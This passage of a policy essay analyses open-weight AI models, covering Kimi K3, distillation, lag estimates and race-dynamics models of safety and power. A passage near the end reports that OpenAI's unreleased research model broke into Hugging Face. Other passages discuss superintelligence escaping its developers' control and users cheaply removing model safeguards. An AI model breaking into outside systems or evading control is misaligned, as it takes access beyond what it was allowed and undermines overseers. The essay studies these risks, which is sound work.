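Free weights also save a serious competitor less computing than one might expect. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. If the final run takes a quarter of a developer's research computing, starting from someone else's weights saves that quarter and perhaps some of the experiments. The saving matters more to companies that would never have pre-trained a large model, such as Harvey, which built its legal model on K3.

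### From Mamba to Kimi K3

Published methods can help developers who don't use the released weights. For example, researchers have published alternatives to standard attention, in which a language model compares each new token (roughly a word) with all the earlier ones. A text twice as long therefore needs about four times as many comparisons. Mamba, which came largely from academic research, instead keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as the model processes the text. Gated DeltaNet, published in late 2024, built on Mamba by improving how the model erases and overwrites its memory.

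Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, controls separately when each value in the memory is overwritten. In an experimental model Moonshot released in 2025, it cut memory use by up to 75% and produced text up to six times as fast on million-token inputs, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. K3 uses it in three of every four attention layers. Lambert, who worked on a related model, Olmo Hybrid, notes that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models also use a hybrid design, though theirs is closer to Mamba.

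K3 has a second new component, which lets each layer of the model choose which earlier layers to draw on. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this component matched an ordinary one while using 20% less computing power for training. Moonshot published both components, with code, before it released K3. The company says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to train as Kimi K2 because of these components, a design that activates only 16 of the model's 896 specialized parts at a time, and better training methods and data. A 20% saving is a factor of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8), so if the gains multiply, everything else contributed a factor of about two.

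But Epoch AI points out that large laboratories also follow the academic literature closely. It adds that some methods, including the Transformer design behind nearly all language models, save more computation at larger scales and so favor whoever has the most chips. Published methods therefore improve followers' models but do not necessarily bring them closer to the frontier.

Secrecy doesn't prevent copying either. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories released their own within months. Once competitors see that something works, they know it is worth the effort, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

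### Distillation and the dispute over Chinese progress

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the method that most clearly favors followers, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, which used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 97.3% on a competition mathematics test and 71.5% on a graduate-level science test. The largest distilled model scored 94.3% in mathematics and 62.1% in science, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% and 33.8%. A narrow skill evidently transfers to a small model much better than broad knowledge does.

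Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can let a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. If it reduced the computing power needed by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would shrink to a little over threefold. Developers still need their own large-scale trial-and-error training to get strong reasoning in many settings.

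Competitors can distill a model even if its developer keeps the weights private, but the developer can close suspicious accounts or sell its best model only to customers it trusts. These safeguards don't work for an open-weight model, because people can run it on their own machines and generate as much training data as they like. But its answers are usually less useful for training than those of the closed models ahead of it, so the release of K3's weights added little for a laboratory that can already get answers from Claude.

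How much K3 relied on distillation is disputed. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips under US export controls. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weakness at hacking supports the distillation charge. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so data collected from Claude would include plenty of ordinary programming but few attacks. A model trained on that data would do well on general tests and poorly on hacking, as K3 did. On a test of writing attacks on the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20.

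K3 may instead look weak at hacking mainly because the American models had improved unusually quickly that spring. It still did better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, which scored 24% on the same test. GLM-5.2 also does not show the same relative weakness in hacking. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. If refusals by closed models left a gap in every model distilled from them, GLM-5.2 should have been relatively worse at hacking, unless Zhipu distilled much less than Moonshot.

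Fable came out only about five weeks before K3, so Moonshot had time to use its answers late in post-training but hardly enough to build the model around them. Moonshot could have used older Claude models, and Anthropic had already accused it, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude. But the more powerful Moonshot's chips were, the less distillation is needed to explain K3, so each of Kratsios's two accusations partly weakens the case for the other.

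Lambert thinks distillation made at most a relatively small contribution, and that Chinese companies build good models much as American companies do. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks K3 clearly learned from Claude, probably in large part from Fable, but that this is far from the full explanation. Neither view suggests that a perfect defense against distillation would restore a long American lead. Nobody outside Moonshot has measured how much distillation contributed.

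### Other companies' computers

Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within days of launching K3, but other companies could serve the model as soon as they had the weights. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume OpenAI's paid developer service handled at the end of March.

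When other companies serve an open model, its maker can benefit as well as its customers. According to Lambert, Chinese laboratories have been able to use a larger share of their chips for training because they had fewer customers to serve, and a popular model threatens that advantage. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and needs 6,000 to meet demand, leaving 4,000 for research. If other companies take over half of the demand, the developer has 7,000 for research but gives up some revenue.

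Open weights also help companies that have many chips but a weaker model. In July, Lambert ranked Google and Meta below Moonshot, although both have far greater resources. Either could run more copies of K3 than Moonshot can and use them for its own research. Epoch AI is unsure how the gap will change, but notes that the leading laboratories could widen their lead by running more of the best AI models to speed up their research. Open weights reduce that advantage by letting everyone else do research with a model that is only a few months behind.

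### Measuring the open lag

The newest estimates come from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026). Raschka compared the date each major open model's weights became public with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open model available, it was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, so a figure from a launch day is close to the minimum.

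Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter rule that required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's. The two rules can give different results when scores are close. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and GPT-5.2 scored 153.7, with margins of error of several points, so K2.6 can count as level with GPT-5.2 under the looser rule but not under the stricter one.

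The two methods also measure the lag of open models from different dates, so some of the disagreement about its length is a matter of definition. Suppose a closed model scores 150 in January, another scores 160 in April, and an open model reaches 150 in June. Raschka would call that a lag of five months, because a closed model first scored 150 in January. Epoch AI would call it two months, because 150 was still the best score until April.

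Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can finish half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. The best closed models can finish tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models are about 4.4 months behind. Mozilla found that it doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but trends fitted to a few recent models often change.

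The most detailed study of hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated corporate networks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on a 32-step attack. Open models had trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a later estimate by Epoch AI for GLM-5.3. Other measurements cover narrower abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one of furniture assembly from photographs, and The Decoder covered a study of hacking by Lyptus Research.

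| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | About 8 months |
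| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Best available, 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Best available, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder | Hacking, length of tasks | Best available, 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

Lambert guessed that K3 was three to five months behind the frontier, which fits Raschka's figure of 95 days. Mowshowitz put the lag at four months or more, most likely six, and thought K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training.

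It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's general estimate, which averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, has since risen slightly. Raschka finds no steady trend. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for R1 in 2025. Cloutier and colleagues find a cycle in which a closed laboratory makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then others work out how it was done. Open models took about eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model and about five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the study treats as the start of the era of AI agents. If an earlier era of simple chatbots is included, the catch-up time has halved with each generation, but there have been only three generations.

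### Why the lag may be longer than benchmarks suggest

Developers can train on problems that closely resemble those in a public benchmark. Epoch AI reports that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune them harder for the public tests. Clark, an Anthropic founder with an interest in the answer, suspected this of K3, which seemed brittle outside the usual tasks. Cloutier and colleagues gave K3 a higher overall score than Fable 5 in their own comparison but still prefer Fable for their daily work.

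Short questions may also miss a difference that appears in long projects. In AISI's simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan, and had fewer tests of this kind, so it treats the larger, seven-month figure as weaker evidence. But automated AI research is also long and open-ended, so that figure is the more relevant one for an intelligence explosion.

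Public rankings also omit unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose for the sake of argument, it had that capability 114 days before Fable came out. Amazon's Ergo, which reached Fable 5's level 175 days after its release, would then be 289 days behind, minus the time Amazon had Ergo before publishing it.

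All these figures measure the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, so they don't show when open models will match today's best closed model. AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon an open model would repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models, and thinks its tests slightly underestimate them. This error is probably smaller than those from benchmark tuning and unreleased models, which make the lag behind the frontier look shorter, so the true lag is likely to be several months longer than Raschka's 64 days.

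### A slower frontier with earlier public access

If open releases both slow frontier progress and shorten the lag between closed and open models, a dangerous capability could be developed later but become public sooner. Suppose a closed model would reach the capability in month 12 and an open model would follow 10 months later, in month 22. If more openness slows frontier progress by 20% and cuts the lag to four months, a closed model reaches the capability in month 15 (12 ÷ 0.8), and anyone can download an open model with it in month 19, three months earlier than before.

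| Frontier speed | Open lag | Frontier reaches the capability | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 months | Month 12 | Month 22 |
| 10% slower | 4 months | Month 13.3 | Month 17.3 |
| 20% slower | 4 months | Month 15 | Month 19 |
| One third slower | 4 months | Month 18 | Month 22 |
| Half as fast | 4 months | Month 24 | Month 28 |

The frontier has to slow by a third before public access comes no sooner. More generally, if the capability is D months away at the original speed and the frontier slows by a fraction s, public access comes no sooner when

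D × s / (1 − s) ≥ reduction in the lag

The required slowdown is smaller for more distant capabilities, because the delay from a slower frontier grows each month, while the lag shrinks only once. A 20% slowdown cancels the six-month cut in the lag for a capability 24 months away, and about 14% is enough for one 36 months away. The required slowdown also depends on how long the lag would otherwise have been. If it had been seven months instead of 10, the 20% slowdown in the original example would leave public access at month 19 either way.

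People who mainly fear superintelligence escaping its developers' control should care most about when the frontier reaches the capability, so they would welcome the delay from month 12 to month 15. Those who mainly fear criminals would object that criminals can download it earlier, in month 19 instead of month 22. Both groups should notice that the gap between the two events shrinks from 10 months to four. AISI describes this gap as a chance for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers have anything similar.

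The example assumes that the frontier slows immediately and stays slow. If lost profits deter developers least when they expect an enormous prize, the slowdown could disappear in the last few months before they reach a dangerous capability, but the lag would still be shorter.

### Do open releases speed up the frontier?

The example also depends on the assumption that openness slows the frontier. Many researchers expect openness to speed it up, since everyone can build on what others publish. DeepLearning.AI concluded from K3's design that all developers benefit when laboratories short of computing power find clever methods and publish them. Mowshowitz sees a straightforward case that open models have sped up the frontier this way, and thinks the effect was important in the past.

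This argument is much more convincing for methods than for weights, which are of little use to a laboratory that already has a better model. The cost of a frontier training run has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If a leading laboratory could apply all of K3's 2.5-fold efficiency gain to its own training, that would equal a little over a year of cost growth. The 20% saving from K3's new connections between layers would equal about three months.

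These are upper limits, because the leaders have probably found some equivalent methods already. Moonshot measured its gain against its own older model, not against the best closed ones. Epoch AI observes that many of the most notable advances, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had the most computing power for testing ideas. Still, smaller laboratories have produced methods of their own, and a leader that adopts one only has to check that it works at scale.

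Such savings could offset lost revenue. Suppose competition from open models cuts a closed laboratory's training budget by 20%, and the laboratory then adopts a published method that needs 20% less computing power for the same result. It can still train the model it had planned. Openness would slow this laboratory only if it cut the training budget by a larger percentage than published methods cut the computing power needed.

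On present evidence, open releases may well have sped up the frontier slightly. Methods borrowed from them are already in use, and there is little sign so far that open models have prevented any leading laboratory from carrying out a training run. Future releases could slow the frontier if they take much more revenue from closed laboratories. If computing power matters most, as Epoch AI concludes, a large and lasting loss of revenue should slow the frontier more than an occasional borrowed method speeds it up.

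The balance also depends on what developers publish. A company that released weights without a technical report would put the same pressure on prices but give the leaders less help. Outsiders could still learn much of the model's design from the files needed to run it, but the company could keep its data and training procedure private.

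## What a smaller lead does to caution and to power

Open releases can affect safety by shrinking the leading developer's lead, even if they don't change the speed of the frontier. A developer far ahead can stop and check its work, while one that is barely ahead may feel it has to press on. But a developer far ahead could also gain enormous power. Bostrom examined both effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), years before anyone could download a near-frontier language model. He used "openness" mostly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly.

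### Why companies publish their research

A company that publishes an idea gives up some of the profit from it. Bostrom's most interesting explanation for why companies publish anyway is that researchers insist on it. Papers build researchers' reputations and raise their market value, and talented young researchers have the most to gain, so a secretive company has trouble hiring them. Doing original research also keeps a company's staff able to understand and use other people's research. Copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start even after publishing. A company may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, as chip makers do.

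Bostrom distinguishes between how a general rule of openness and a single developer's choice to publish affect the speed of AI development. A rule that pushes everyone to publish reduces the profit that every developer expects from new ideas, but it also prevents duplicated work and patent disputes, so Bostrom could not tell whether it would speed up AI or slow it down. One developer's decision to publish probably speeds up progress, because it adds to what everyone knows and leaves other developers' incentives mostly intact.

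Bostrom makes an exception for research on a product that competes directly with commercial ones. Kimi K3 is such a product, so his argument doesn't contradict Dean Ball's claim that free models deter investment. Bostrom expected openness to affect the speed of AI development only modestly, and thought it mattered more that it would make the race closer.

### Room to pause

If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the frontier. Bostrom is concerned about the last stage before superintelligence, because some safety work may be possible only when the system is almost finished. Suppose it takes six months to design, build and test the controls for a system that otherwise works. A developer with a year's lead can do this and still be first, but one with a two-month lead will lose the lead partway through, perhaps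 to someone who skips the work.

A smaller lead also makes it harder for a developer to accept safety measures that reduce a system's usefulness. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could use the slow version while looking for better controls or negotiating with other countries, but a developer with a close competitor could not.

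A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each developer near the frontier has an independent 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three developers is willing, and a 65% chance that at least one of ten is.

The leading closed laboratories are already only a few months apart, which limits the difference an open model makes to any one of them. Suppose one closed laboratory leads another by a month and the best open model by four. The leader can pause for only a month before the other laboratory catches up, whether or not the open model exists.

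The open model matters much more if the closed laboratories agree to pause together. They would have about four months before open developers caught up, which is too short for Bostrom's six months of safety work. A ten-month lag would have been long enough. Open developers might take longer to pass the frontier than to reach it, since they would no longer have a better model to imitate, but a short open lag still does the most harm to restraint agreed among the leaders.

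### Openness about safety, capability and goals

Bostrom strongly favors publishing safety techniques, as long as this doesn't give away much else. Outsiders may be especially useful in safety work, because tests tend to show how capable a system is, while developers can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since they don't profit from the system. But safety researchers already publish much of their work, so a general increase in openness would probably help capability research more than safety research.

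Publishing what a system can do, without explaining how to build it, lets governments and other institutions prepare, but competitors may learn that they are close and try harder. Bostrom is more positive about openness on goals and governance. If competitors expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Companies could strengthen this expectation by owning shares in one another.

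In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) argued that papers are less dangerous than code, because other researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from a paper alone. Krakovna suggested that developers could publish the code for a system's objective without the code that pursues it, so that the public could check what the system was meant to achieve. The two are harder to separate in a language model, because training encodes much of what it pursues in the weights. A company can still publish its safety tests and a description of how its model should behave while keeping the weights private.

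Bostrom thought early openness might do little harm, because competitors would learn most of the same ideas before the final stage anyway. A developer could publish at first and stop later. But if it can stop at any time, its openness is not a credible promise to share superintelligence. OpenAI, which Bostrom described as having openness built into its brand, now keeps its best models closed.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

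*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

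Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for hostility. The teams don't care which team succeeds if e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The effect of a lead is clearest when all the teams know one another's capabilities. Suppose the best team is ahead of the second by an amount D. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level at least D below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two payoffs are equal, at

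s = D / e

or choose complete safety if D is larger than e. With a lead of 0.4 and hostility of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If open releases halve the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. But if hostility also halved, the risk would return to 20%.

When no team knows even its own capability, each one weighs a better chance of winning against a riskier win. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds to the danger. The gain and the loss balance at

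s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. More teams or more hostility therefore mean less safety. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take greater risks to make up for their weakness.

The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. At that value, the best possible team leads the worst possible team by twice as much as any team can gain by dropping all precautions.

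| Teams | Hostility | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These patterns have exceptions. If µ is 6, hostility is 0.5 and teams know only their own capabilities, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble. Knowing every team's capabilities can also lower the risk when the differences between them are small. With two teams, µ of 0.5 and hostility of 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capabilities and 67% if they know everyone's.

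An open release changes several of these quantities at once. It brings in more teams, makes their capabilities more equal and shows everyone what at least one team can do. In most cases, these changes raise the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to build trust. Openness could therefore reduce hostility while shortening leads, and their model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

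### How realistic is the race to the bottom?

In the 2013 model, even the slightest advantage guarantees victory, so a small cut in safety can greatly improve the chance of winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models races in which a small lead only improves a country's chances. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. Revealing capabilities can then lower the risk, because countries that discover they are far apart compete less. An open release might calm a race if it still leaves followers well behind, but it could make the race more dangerous if it shows that they are almost level.

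*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competition between countries, concerns when a country will deploy a technology before learning to make it safe. If the two countries are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Open model weights that help it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology before it is safe.

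*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some evidence, from people playing a simplified AI race. Participants who needed to recover from a disadvantage were drawn to unsafe development. This finding came from exploratory analyses, and companies may not behave like individual players. If it does carry over to companies, open models could make followers more careful, since they could stay in the race by downloading a model instead of taking risks. But a former leader that had just lost its advantage might become less careful.

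### Which developers choose to open their models

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats openness as a decision each developer makes to improve its place in the race. Each developer has a score for its scientific progress and tries to maximize the difference between its score and its best competitor's. Publishing a model raises the developer's own score, because outsiders fix bugs, improve the model and become easier to recruit. It also raises competitors' scores, because they can study the model and build on it.

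Suppose a leader stands at 10 and a follower at 6. If the follower opens its model, it gains 2 and the leader gains 1. If the leader opens its model, it gains 1 and the follower gains 3.

| Who opens | Leader's position | Follower's position | Leader's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Only the follower | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Only the leader | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Both | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The gap narrows by 1 if the follower opens its model and by 2 if the leader opens its own, regardless of what the other does. So the follower opens and the leader stays closed, which fits the evidence that companies become less likely to publish a model as their lead grows.

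With only two developers, however, the starting positions don't affect either decision. A developer opens its model whenever it gains more from doing so than its competitor does. Followers open in this example because the leader has little to learn from them. If the follower's model came with a training method that gave the leader 3 instead of 1, the follower would keep the model private. K3's efficiency gains show that leaders can have something to learn from followers.

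A follower may also be willing to help other followers. If a third developer starts at 5 and the second developer's release raises it to 8, the second developer is level with a competitor it used to beat. But the second developer is still closer to the leader, and second place is worth nothing in this model. This could be one reason Chinese developers publish work that their Chinese competitors can use.

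The model also allows partial openness, such as releasing weights without training data. Suppose opening completely would add 2 to a leader at 10, nothing to a rival at 9, and 4 to a weaker rival at 6. The leader does best by opening three-quarters of the way, which brings the weaker rival up to 9. If the leader opened further, the weaker rival would become its closest competitor and would gain twice as much as the leader from the additional openness.

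Mladenovic and colleagues assume that openness adds to progress, and they leave out profits. In their example, the follower's release moves the frontier from 10 to 11, so their model can't be used to test Ball's claim that such releases slow the frontier. Lost revenue could also change which developers choose openness. If the follower's free AI model cost the leader enough revenue to set its research back by 2, the gap would shrink to 1 instead of 3, and the follower would have more reason to publish. If the follower lost enough revenue to set its own research back by 3, it would end at 5 against the leader's 11 and do better to stay closed.

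Mladenovic and colleagues also define the socially best outcome as the one with the most total progress. By that standard, the outcome is worse when the leader stays closed, since its release would add 4 to the total and the follower's adds only 3. People who want to avoid extremely rapid development would probably see the slower progress as a benefit.

### A lead that won't last is worth less

Openness may reduce the value of winning, which models of reckless racing take as given. If competitors can download something similar a few months later, the winner's advantage is brief and the losers soon catch up. Suppose exclusive use of a capability is worth $1 billion a month to a laboratory, and rushing to be first costs $5 billion. Rushing pays if the lead will last ten months but not if it will last four. Theft also shortens the lead, so better security for model weights could make laboratories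 race harder.

To illustrate how large the effect could be, Gan models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize, relative to a rival, by 2.5. The laboratories take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, figures Gan borrows from another group's scenario.

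| Change to Gan's scenario | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| Early arrival matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| Early arrival matters twice as much | 15 months | 81% |
| Two laboratories instead of three | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories instead of three | 15 months | 81% |

An open release could have opposing effects on a race, because it could make arriving early matter less but also bring in another laboratory. The exact figures depend on an invented scenario and mean little, but they show that a less valuable lead could slow a race considerably.

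The argument is weaker if a short lead is enough to win permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. If superintelligence could secure such an advantage within weeks, the prospect of an open model four months later would deter nobody.

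Governments may think this way more often than companies do. A commenter on *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* describes a country that has given up on catching up and spends its money on other defenses. Then a strong open model appears, the country's researchers learn from it, and the race looks winnable. Another commenter points out that open developers can race each other too. A developer that would like AI to slow down, but also enjoys having the best open model, may rush to release a new one when a competitor overtakes it.

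A close race can also encourage restraint if everyone in it fears the same disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race between two companies in which the best model becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of safety knowledge, which advances at a steady rate. A disaster ends both companies' profits. Both companies race when the danger is low. If the danger is high enough, the leader may pause until the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

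Open releases might help here by letting the follower catch up sooner. But Bostrom's leader faces many competitors, at least one of which doesn't mind the danger. The race is likely to look more like Bostrom's version as open releases bring more developers to the frontier.

### The power of a few companies or one state

Some people fear a long lead more than a close race. In 2015 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", as Bostrom recounts. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* in 2026 that a handful of private companies were coming to decide who could work at the frontier and on what. He accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but replies that "good intentions are not a governance system".

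Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly degrade some of a product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. A company running a closed model can do this without its customers knowing, but people who run an open-weight model on their own machines control which version they use. For the same reason, no government can cut off a country that has already downloaded the weights, and can only hope that the developer keeps the next version private.

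Konwinski supports openness, but not unconditionally, and proposes a research commons with public and private funding. Scientists from many institutions would share its frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes its scientists would find safety techniques and designs that those laboratories overlook.

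Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits of superintelligence, but power could still be concentrated. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, which rich companies and governments can buy. K3, for example, needs dozens of specialized chips. Openness could therefore move power from AI laboratories to cloud companies and states that are already powerful.

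Small groups could gain instead if the last obstacle is an idea. Suppose building superintelligence takes five new ideas, and a small group has a 10% chance of finding any one of them in a given period. A group ten times as large has a 65% chance of finding each (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If both must find all five in secret, the small group's chance of success is 1 in 100,000 and the large group's is about 12%. If four of the ideas are already public, their chances rise to 10% and 65%. The large group is still ahead, but the small one is now a serious contender, and whether that is good depends on who is in it.

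Bostrom doubts that many AI systems of similar ability would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published code or weights may all share the same flaw, and rival systems would not necessarily act in people's interests. With many powerful actors, it may also be harder to reach any agreement, including a ban on technologies that make attack much easier than defense.

### Present and future people

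Bostrom's overall conclusion depends on whose interests count. If only people alive today count, faster progress is attractive because it might save some of their lives. A close race also looks better because it makes the benefits more likely to reach everyone, and most people would gain far more from getting a small share of an immense fortune than from having a small share become a large one.

If future people count as much as people alive today, reducing the risk of extinction matters most, and losing the option to pause is a strong reason not to publish code and algorithms. Openness about safety and goals looks good whether or not future people count equally.

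Even people who care only about the present should worry about a close race, because they would die in a disaster too. For them, a rise in extinction risk of about 0.75 percentage points cancels the benefit of getting superintelligence a year earlier. In the first example from *Racing to the Precipice*, halving the leader's advantage raised the risk by 40 percentage points. The real effect could be much smaller and still outweigh the gain in speed, especially as Bostrom expects that gain to be modest.

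### A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself

The arguments about insecure leads and about power are both weaker for a laboratory that uses its best model only internally, to automate research. Competitors can't distill a model whose answers they never see, so the laboratory's lead is fairly secure unless someone steals the weights or researchers leave with what they know. The laboratory also gains faster research from the model instead of sales, so cheap open models affect it mainly by reducing the income from its older products.

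Suppose such a laboratory is four months ahead, and its internal model makes its research four times as fast. In six months it makes 24 months of progress at the old pace. Competitors still working at the old pace make six, so the lead grows from four months of progress to 22. If they can download an open model that doubles their speed, they make 12 months of progress and the lead grows to 16, so they still fall further behind, but by considerably less.

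The laboratory could now take a long pause without losing its lead. Its competitors would need 22 months to catch up without the open model and eight months with it, and even eight months is enough for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. But a laboratory whose lead grows every month has a strong reason to continue, and outsiders might not know there was anything to pause.

Secrecy also makes mutual restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if each company sees the other's progress only when a model is deployed. Suppose a racing company advances twice as fast as safety knowledge. If it races secretly for six months while its competitor keeps to the safe pace, it gains a lead worth three months of racing. If models stay hidden for a year, the lead is worth six months. When the danger is moderate, companies can sustain restraint only if progress is hidden for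 a short time, but when the danger is high enough, they can sustain it however long progress is hidden, because cheating is too dangerous even for the company that cheats.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal capabilities is important. A closed laboratory could provide this without publishing its weights. Since competitors might race harder if they learned they were close, the laboratory could report to a regulator instead of the public. Bostrom similarly mentions developers choosing particular audiences for what they disclose.

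Open models would do little to limit this laboratory's power. They stop a company from charging whatever it likes for abilities its models had last year, and they let outsiders do some automated research. But if the laboratory's private models designed new weapons or a better successor, the public would have nothing comparable. In July 2026, people outside OpenAI learned what its unreleased research model could do because the model had broken into Hugging Face.

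## How open release changes malicious use

OpenAI could shut down the research model that broke into Hugging Face because it controlled every copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power permanently. If criminals later find a use for the model that nobody foresaw, the developer can take down the file, but it can't delete the copies people have already made.

The developer also can't see what those people do, because nobody monitors an open-weight model on a private machine. Users can remove the safeguards too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this takes little expertise or money, and that Hugging Face already offers thousands of models altered to remove their safeguards. AISI concludes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

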